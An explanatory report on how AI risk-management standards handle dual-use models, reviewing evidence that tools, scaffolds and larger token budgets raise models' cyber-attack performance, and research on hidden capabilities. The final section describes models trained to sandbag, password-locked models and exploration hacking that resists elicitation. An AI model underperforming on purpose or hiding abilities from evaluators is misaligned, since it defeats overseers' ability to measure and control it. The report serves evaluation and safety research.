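**Identification.** Engineers have established techniques for identifying hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a system to find dangerous deviations from the design. For a chemical plant, "more pressure" leads the team to consider a burst pipe. The method works well for scale, since a team can usefully ask about "more attempts", "more tokens" and "more users". Clever prompts are also easy to identify as a hazard in general terms.

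Other techniques transfer less well. Failure mode and effects analysis divides a system into parts and examines how each could fail, but a model that breaks into a server for a criminal has competently done what its user wanted, so it has not failed in the engineering sense. Working backwards from the harm, as in fishbone analysis, avoids this problem, although Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that it handles non-linear interactions poorly. Records of past incidents help only a little. Most incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which over-represent events that attracted attention, and they cannot include attacks that have only just become possible.

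The procedure works least well at the analysis step, where the developer has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Small differences in a prompt can change a test result considerably, and testers may give the model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process whose repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A developer can get consistent and comparable results by running the same 500 chat questions every quarter, but those results may not be a valid measure of what an attacker could do with a command line. The standard does not specify how to determine whether they are.

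Besides a good capability test, the developer needs to know how many people will attempt an attack, how often the model will help them and how well the targets defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues describe recent work that divides an attack into stages, estimates success and cost at each stage with and without AI, and combines the estimates. This method fits the ISO process well, but its inputs remain uncertain, and modellers may have to rely on expert judgement for rare and severe events.

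**Evaluation.** The developer compares the estimated risk with the criteria it set at the beginning. Mature industries have numerical limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Flight-hours and plant-years are fairly stable units, but AI models have no obvious equivalent.

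The choice of unit matters because use can grow quickly. If the developer tolerates one serious intrusion a year and expects 10 million coding jobs, it can accept one intrusion per 10 million jobs. If the number of jobs grows to a billion, it can accept only one per billion. A developer that wrote its limit per job would keep passing its own evaluation while expected intrusions rose a hundredfold. A limit per year avoids this, provided someone updates the usage figure.

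Frontier developers usually set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. These are easier to test, but they do not account for how many people have access or how strong the defences are, so two deployments with very different risks can fall on the same side of a threshold.

**Treatment.** While the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can limit each account's use, watch for attacks and release new features gradually. These measures deal with scale fairly directly. Filters and trained refusals deal with harmful prompts less reliably, and Ziosi and colleagues found little evidence of how well many such controls work over long periods of real use. When customers build the model into their own products, the developer depends on contracts and on the information it gives them. ISO/IEC 42001 gives the example of a supplier that treats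 a risk by informing the customer, who then treats it. This is reasonable if the customer is a careful company but useless if the customer is the attacker. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer limit accounts or watch for abuse.

The steps of the process are still a sensible order of work for a dual-use model, and a developer that skipped them would probably do worse. The serious failures concern measurement and additions made by people the developer doesn't control.

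### What the gap analyses found

Ziosi and colleagues reached a compatible result using a different method. They followed the structure of ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, and compared established practice with what frontier AI developers do. They also classified each open problem by its cause and named the people best placed to work on it.

Of the ten problems in the planning stage, where organisations set scope, objectives and criteria, the paper attributes five to poor implementation, five to conflicts with established frameworks and none to a lack of scientific consensus. In risk analysis, it attributes five of the eleven problems to a lack of consensus. A standards committee could therefore make progress on planning now, while much of the work on analysis has to wait for better measurement methods.

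The paper classes the inclusion of foreseeable misuse as an implementation problem, which implies that organisations already have this duty and are carrying it out badly. It also classes the neglect of tools, access and deployment settings during risk identification as an implementation problem. Many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and give less systematic attention to the circumstances in which people use it. The paper classes system boundaries as a conflict with traditional risk management, so better compliance would not be enough to resolve it.

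The classification of misuse is open to challenge because Ziosi and colleagues also describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems. It is hard to blame an organisation for poorly implementing a method that barely exists. All the classifications are expert judgements about a body of literature, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a stage with few listed problems may be one that researchers have neglected.

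Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) and Ziosi et al. (2025) looked for gaps by comparing frontier AI practice with mature standards in healthcare and other sectors. Such comparisons are good evidence of what AI lacks, but weaker evidence that it could borrow the missing parts, since a heart monitor has one job and a general-purpose model has many.

The problem of later enhancement is clearer with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories by what they do. Most have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, but their legal position depends on the field they work in, the actions they take and whose rights are at stake. For example, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, while one that answers customers' queries is usually subject to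 lighter requirements, even if both use the same model.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that the basic task of an AI agent's provider is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. ISO/IEC 42001 partly covers this. It recommends documenting system components and data, and requires organisations to consider the people affected, but it has no equivalent provision for listing the system's external actions. For a dual-use model, that list would be the most informative part of the inventory, because it would show whether the model can run commands or only write them.

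Nannini and colleagues also find that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 would not fix this, because it covers only the company's processes. However, the researchers think the existing legal framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, and that detailed analysis of how to apply it is missing. This supports the view that the gap is real but can be closed. Their account of what future European standards will require is partly inferred from the Act, because most of the drafts were still confidential.

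Insurers have a commercial reason to distinguish good management from a safe system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for prescriptive standards for AI agents and accredited auditors to check them, modeled on Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. The paper reports that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses surveyed had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Trout works for a company that insures AI and would benefit from a larger market.

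According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between annual reviews. Much of the growth comes from new models, and adopting one should count as a significant change that leads to a fresh assessment regardless of the schedule. The annual review is a weaker safeguard when an old model gains abilities through better scaffolds, because the company may not recognise this as a significant change.

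### Revising the standards or extending them

Revisions have so far done little to close the gap. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, published in Slovenia as SIST's *Information technology* (2026), keeps the 2023 text, so it treats tasks, tools and changes the same way. Two of the supporting standards listed by Nannini and colleagues are more relevant to language models: the drafts of ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating natural-language processing, and ISO/IEC 24970, on logging. Good logs could show which tools an agent used before an incident. By contrast, the second edition of ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance, covers the narrow tasks of classification, regression, clustering and recommendation.

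The alternative is to leave the general standard unchanged and write a profile, a set of more specific practices for one kind of system. Barrett and Newman's group, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for general-purpose models by adding content under the existing headings of NIST's framework. Where the framework refers to intended purposes and settings, they add foreseeable misuse and abuse, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under measurement, they recommend red-teaming to find dangerous capabilities and tracking important risks even when nobody can yet measure them. They also recommend that developers check all of the profile's high-priority steps before making a major investment in training or releasing a model.

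The profile also offers a rule for dividing responsibility. An organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Under this rule, the original developer would test the model's underlying capabilities, and the company that adds a command line would test the combination. This is a sensible answer to the boundary problem, but it relies on the second company knowing about the rule and choosing to follow it.

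Barrett and colleagues say the profile is mainly for developers of large, advanced models, and warn that it lacks some of the guidance needed for applications in particular sectors. The 2025 version focuses even more on the model and less on the systems built on it. It added the risk that a model might deliberately underperform in tests, and kept AI agents on its list of subjects for future versions. The profile therefore addresses the problem of intended use more fully than enhancements that customers make later.

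The profile fits under NIST's headings, which is good evidence for the defenders of general standards. They can point out that these texts are broad on purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size and expressly avoids detailed instructions on management processes, so both a clinic that buys one diagnostic tool and a company that trains frontier models can use it. The OECD describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance that any organisation can adapt to its context. If the drafters had specified token budgets and attack tools in 2023, those details would have been irrelevant to the clinic and out of date for the frontier developer within months.

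Defenders of these standards can also cite clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 that critics tend to overlook. It recommends that organisations analyse how people could misuse their systems and consider whether unanticipated uses are appropriate. It also requires them to determine which methods will give valid results. An auditor who understood language models could use this requirement to challenge a developer that had tested a coding agent only with short chat questions.

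The argument is a convincing defence of the standard's design, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to rely on a certificate. Suppose two developers keep equally orderly records. One tested its model with a command line, several million tokens and a skilled operator, while the other asked its model a few hundred questions and recorded its reasons for stopping. Whether both obtain a certificate depends on how much their auditors know about eliciting capabilities, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum that would rule out the weaker test.

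## Benchmark evidence on prompts, tools and computing budgets

By 2023, researchers had published many ways of improving a model after its main training. They measured these gains on different benchmarks, and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) re-analysed the published results and converted them into a common unit, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

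They sorted these post-training enhancements into five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or web browser, which the model learns to use;
- prompting methods, which change the text the model receives;
- scaffolds, including ones that divide the work among several copies of the model;
- solution choice, where the model produces several answers and a program or a second model picks one;
- data, meaning more or better examples for fine-tuning.

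### Compute-equivalent gain

The common unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of computing C, and measure its performance without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again. Call the new score p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computing that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
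4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 on a benchmark means that the enhancement helped as much as five times the training computing would have.

Toolformer is an existing language model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 260 million tokens in total. At six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, that is about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1% of the approximately 1.5 × 10²² used to train the original model.

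GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, some 20 times as many as Toolformer. Toolformer, using its tools, still beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues could not calculate C′ directly because nobody had trained a model without tools that exactly matched Toolformer. But GPT-3 fell short with about 20 times the training computation, so C′ must be more than 20 times C, and the gain is above 20.

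The gain from tools depended heavily on the task. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times as much computing. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, although it could use a translation tool.

### What the 2023 estimates are worth

Most of the enhancements in the survey produced gains above 5, and some produced gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The table gives one example of each type of enhancement.

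| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffold | An agent that writes code, tests it and reflects on failures | Above 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
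| Solution choice | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on mathematics problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, above 67 on harder mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who invent a method tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. Some comparisons, including the one between Toolformer and GPT-3, involved models from different families, so part of the difference in performance may come from their design or training data. For step-by-step prompting, the largest model in the original comparison had too little training for its size, which made extra computing look less useful than it was. Estimates based on a newer set of models were much lower.

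Many of the gains were also confined to one domain. A calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, while more training compute tends to help with almost everything. A gain of 20 from a calculator therefore does not make a model as capable overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. The gains from several enhancements also cannot be multiplied together, because they probably overlap.

A more basic problem for dual-use models is that the compute-equivalent gain is undefined when no model could do a task without the enhancement, because C′ does not exist. One agent in the survey used laboratory robots to synthesise chemicals, which no amount of training would allow a model to do through text alone. The enhancements that matter most for safety may be of this kind.

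The estimates are also three years old. Leading models now reason at length without a special prompt, so nobody should use the 2023 figure for that prompt as a safety margin today. The more durable finding is that people other than the developer could cheaply produce improvements that would otherwise have required much larger training runs. Davidson and colleagues concluded that evaluators should use the best available enhancements when testing for dangerous capabilities and treat the results as a lower bound.

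### Larger token budgets in cyber tests

More recent experiments have focused on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually limit the tokens, steps, time or money for each attempt to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025, these limits had little effect on results. Many models soon lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly made tests more expensive.

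The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that this had changed. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests it ran alongside Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, on models released up to November 2025. The tasks were self-contained security exercises, including "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a system to obtain hidden text. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the model condense its earlier work, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once.

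Recent models performed better with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Almost any attacker, even an amateur, could afford that. Evaluators pay more in total because they need to run many tasks several times each. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which is not much for a large developer.

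Irregular proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $100 and two succeed, each success costs $50. As the budget grows, this figure starts high because very small budgets produce almost no successes, then falls, then rises again as money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible if the aim is to avoid waste, but it is less suitable for finding the limits of a dangerous capability, since a well-funded attacker might pay ten times the minimum for one valuable target.

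AISI acknowledged that it had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The tests also covered only cyber tasks.

### The same experiment in other fields

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. They also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on a simulated network attack.

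In the main experiment, each model had a large token budget, summarised its earlier work when the text grew too long, and could submit up to 999 answers. Each model made five attempts per task with feedback on its answers and five with only confirmation that each answer had been saved. The feedback was whether the answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, its score.

The table compares the budgets that evaluators commonly use with the larger ones in this experiment. Gains are averages across the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own scale.

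| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
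| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is weak evidence because it comes from only 12 problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data, and its margin of ±11.0 is nearly as large as the gain.

The small gains in software engineering partly reflect where the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of the usual range, which was already 7.3 million or 16 million tokens. Both results are consistent with performance that rises steeply at first and then flattens as the budget grows. An evaluator would miss most of the rise with a budget of 1 million tokens, but very little of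 it with a budget at the top of the usual range.

Allowing the model to try again also raised scores, by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam between the first answer and the best one. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 9.3 when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, but is probably closer to what a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would get.

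A tester can spend a fixed token budget on one long attempt or several short ones. Dividing the budget among ten attempts, and giving credit if any succeeded, raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, because each short attempt had fewer tokens in which to make progress. The benefit of splitting generally shrank with newer models, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget. A testing standard that specified only the total number of tokens would therefore leave testers free to divide them in ways that change the score.

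### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues separated progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. Progress thus came more from solving harder tasks, and solving them more consistently, than from using fewer tokens.

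In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests why large computing budgets have become more useful. Developers train models to reason on tasks that each take up to a certain amount of computing. Early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, probably stopped improving when given more than that amount. Some newer models continue to improve far beyond it. Tillman calls this ability compute extrapolation, and developers seem to have begun to master it only within the past year. If this is right, an evaluator cannot determine from a developer's training records how large a budget the model can use.

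Published scores often lack the details needed to compare them. Two scores for the same model may differ only because one evaluator stopped the test earlier. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks they studied, including developers' documents and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit, 57 did not report a turn limit and 28 did not report how many answers the model could submit.

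### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in terms of human working time. Evaluators estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, record how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve to find the task length at which it would succeed at a chosen rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a rate of 80% and estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. This means the model would succeed on four out of five similar cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time, and it may fail at other work an expert could do in 16 minutes.

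AISI estimated in February 2026 that the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that studies how long a task AI agents can complete, implied a similar pace for software engineering, with a doubling about every 4.2 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than AISI's trend predicted.

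AISI kept the token limit for these figures at a deliberately low 2.5 million so that it could compare new models with old ones. Comparability over time is in line with ISO/IEC 42001, but AISI said the limit understated what the new models could do.

AISI later re-estimated the horizons at larger token budgets. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, if the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. An authority that used the slower rate to decide how often to retest would schedule its tests too far apart.

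Agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. AISI's very rough estimate is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that has only run out of tokens appears to have reached the limit of its ability. The link between task length and token use held even for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasted effort alone does not explain it. However, AISI has checked this only in cyber and software engineering, and individual tasks varied a lot around the trend.

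The 14-hour figure is approximate. In AISI's earlier analysis, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Human experts had completed just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and the remaining times were estimates. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. When a model solves the longest tasks this reliably, the suite can show that its time horizon is long but cannot measure how long.

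### Simulated network attacks

Short exercises test skills separately, while a cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must combine them. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. The first, called The Last Ones, involved a 32-step attack on a company network, and the second involved a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

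Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, only a higher token limit. Newer models also did better with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. Results were much weaker on the industrial range, where no attempt got past the third step.

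An earlier version of Mythos Preview tested by AISI did not complete the industrial range. A newer version with the same name later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A certificate that identified the model only by name would not show which version the evaluator had tested.

AISI's estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert also vary, from 14 hours in the paper to about 20 in the later summary. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, however close it was to success.

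Both ranges had weak defences, and the agent started with access to the network. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, according to Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

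Constantin also reports a misconfiguration in the test. AISI nevertheless concluded in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models could compromise a better-protected network without human help. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show their capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

The budget still matters for these models, but it cannot explain all of the difference between generations. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy, while its successors solved it for a few hundred dollars. A standard that named a particular range as its test of dangerous capability could be out of date within months of publication.

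### Where extra computing helped little

On HealthBench, the clearest counterexample, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and continuing to 10 million added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. An agent writing medical advice has no equivalent test, and on HealthBench models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

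Lack of feedback is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The scaffold may have been poorly suited to medical conversations, the grading model may have missed improvements, or the questions may have depended mainly on what the models already knew. The models could also produce better answers than they did in a single long attempt. Splitting the budget into ten separate attempts raised the share of conversations with at least one answer above the median score from 50% to 78%.

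McFadyen and colleagues note from earlier research that longer attempts can also make results worse. Their own curves could not show such a decline, because the researchers counted a task as solved from the first correct answer onwards, whatever the model did next. This method measures what a model can achieve at some point in an attempt, so a hospital that will act on the final answer needs a different measure.

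AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even though average scores rose. A company that replaced one model with another could lose an ability it relied on, or see a safeguard's performance change for a reason not visible in the overall score. This is a good argument for repeating tests on the tasks that matter to a particular deployment, even when the new model scores higher overall.

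### Rising scores and pass marks

If a model solves 30% of tasks with 10 million tokens and its score is still rising, 30% is a lower bound on what it could do with more computing. The result doesn't rule out a score of 50% with a larger token budget.

A score above a threshold is good evidence that the model has the capability, apart from sampling error, but a score below it may only mean that the test ended too soon. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a developer adds safeguards when the success rate reaches 20%. If success rises steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points, and the model crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens. A test with 10 million tokens would therefore not trigger the extra safeguards, but a test with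 20 million would.

Time horizons have the same problem. If the threshold were the ability to complete eight-hour cyber tasks, AISI's frontier estimate would be well below it with 2.5 million tokens and well above it with 50 million, and the developer could truthfully report either result.

Evaluators therefore need to know whether the curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues looked at the second half of the budget and calculated how quickly the score was still rising:

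growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth below 1 counts as weak. If a score rose from 60% to 61% over the second half of the budget, growth would be about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so the curve would still count as rising. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million.

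A flat curve is more informative than a rising one, but it shows a limit only for the tools, scaffold and scoring used in the test. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and expected more elaborate methods to produce higher scores in some fields. Scores may also level off early because the tasks are too hard for a weak model, or because a strong model has few left to solve. A model that is deliberately hiding an ability could also produce a flat curve.

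Raising the budget in every test until scores stop improving would be expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, gave one model up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch, and the model made progress that earlier ones had not. AISI is trying to forecast results at high budgets from attempts at lower ones, and to find the smallest budget that still produces a useful result. Evaluators can at least publish scores at several budgets. For example, a reader who sees a score rise from 5% to 12% to 20% as the budget grows will draw a different conclusion from one who sees only the 5%.

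### From benchmark scores to harm

A high score on a cyber benchmark shows that a model can do certain tasks under certain conditions. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* distinguishes finding a vulnerability from carrying out an attack. The vulnerable code may not run in the version a company uses, an attacker may be unable to reach it, or exploiting it may achieve nothing useful. Tests with known solutions avoid some of this uncertainty, but they depend on planted or documented weaknesses. Searching real software for new weaknesses is more realistic but makes a poor benchmark, because the result depends partly on luck and testers cannot reuse a weakness once it is public.

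Real targets also have people defending them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include active defenders as well as passive, vulnerable systems. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of realistic test networks, agents completed many individual attack tasks, but their results varied greatly between attempts, they struggled with long attacks, and they left warning signs that a defender could have noticed. The Zero Energy results have since superseded the June finding about long attacks, at least for the best models, but they do not establish how well an agent would avoid detection by an alert security team.

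Even with a perfectly realistic range, an evaluator could not convert scores directly into estimates of harm. A model that solves 8% more tasks does not necessarily cause 8% more damage, because the additional tasks may be the hardest and most valuable ones for an attacker, or they may be exercises that have little to do with real attacks.

There is even less evidence for biological and chemical weapons, since none of these budget experiments measured progress towards making one. The largest and best-documented gains come from fields where a computer can check an answer within seconds, whereas someone working in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed. Extra tokens may therefore help less with the practical stages, although they could still help with planning or with interpreting a failed experiment. Evaluators cannot reliably infer how a larger budget would affect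 biological work from either the cyber curves or the flat HealthBench scores.

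## Experiments on capabilities that testing fails to find

A model may fail a test for a dangerous capability because it lacks the capability or because the testers failed to bring it out. The second has happened with real models. In 2024, security researchers at Google built a scaffold called Project Naptime and tried it on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. Tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised scores up to 20-fold, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an account of Google DeepMind's safety plans. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that, with the new scaffold, the same model could exploit 71% of the vulnerabilities in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts.

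A capability that testing missed becomes known only when somebody later finds it, so the known cases don't show how many capabilities testers are still missing. Researchers therefore plant a known capability in a model, hide it, and check which methods recover it.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to copy the answers of a much weaker model. Anyone with the password can measure the full ability, but a tester without it sees only the weaker performance and has to recover the rest by other means. If a model scores 60% with the password, 10% without it and 55% after the tester's efforts, the tester has recovered 90% of the hidden performance.

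The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the letter of a correct option contains much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, but demonstrations from a field that had never been locked did little to recover performance in the locked fields.

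Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations did not fully recover the model's performance. When the demonstrations were answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the level reached with the password, however many answers the testers used. Greenblatt and colleagues considered this a problem for real evaluations, because Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons and cyber capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is worse if a model is better at a task than any person, because nobody can then write good demonstrations.

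A tester who cannot write good answers but can recognise them can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so bad that there was almost nothing to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) also built models that resisted reinforcement learning but quickly regained their abilities after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

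### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering planted capabilities, including putting worked examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse, and fine-tuning it on correct answers. According to a summary by Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

Newer experiments support this on average but include clear exceptions. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models to answer questions badly and then tried to recover their real performance. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions each model answered correctly. The fine-tuning trained only a small set of added parameters, and its scores are averages of five runs.

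| Model | Told to underperform | With five worked examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 16 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 73 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 51 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 20 | 74 |

Fine-tuning did far better than worked examples on Mistral and Llama, but 16 points worse on Qwen. Its results also varied between runs by about 11 points either way for Qwen and 12 for Llama, so a tester who ran it only once could have got a misleading result.

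Niyigaba and colleagues repeated the comparison on models from *The Elicitation Game*. On a password-locked version of Mistral, worked examples gave 58% accuracy and light fine-tuning 39%. On a "circuit-broken" version, in which training disrupts the model's internal activity on the hidden task, worked examples gave 27% and fine-tuning 55%. The better method therefore depends partly on how the capability was hidden, which a tester of a real model does not know. It seems safest to try both, repeat each several times, and report the best result along with all the others.

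Testers with access to a model's internals have more options. Niyigaba and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it answered badly, then adjusted only the components whose connections had changed most. This recovered 64% to 77% accuracy on MMLU across the four models, with less variation between runs than fine-tuning. An outside auditor who can only send prompts could not use this method.

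### An audit with known answers

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could recognise it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

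After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the evaluators had correctly classified only one of the five models. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperformers. Prompting had misled them badly because even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the scores of benign models. A higher score was therefore poor evidence that a model had been underperforming.

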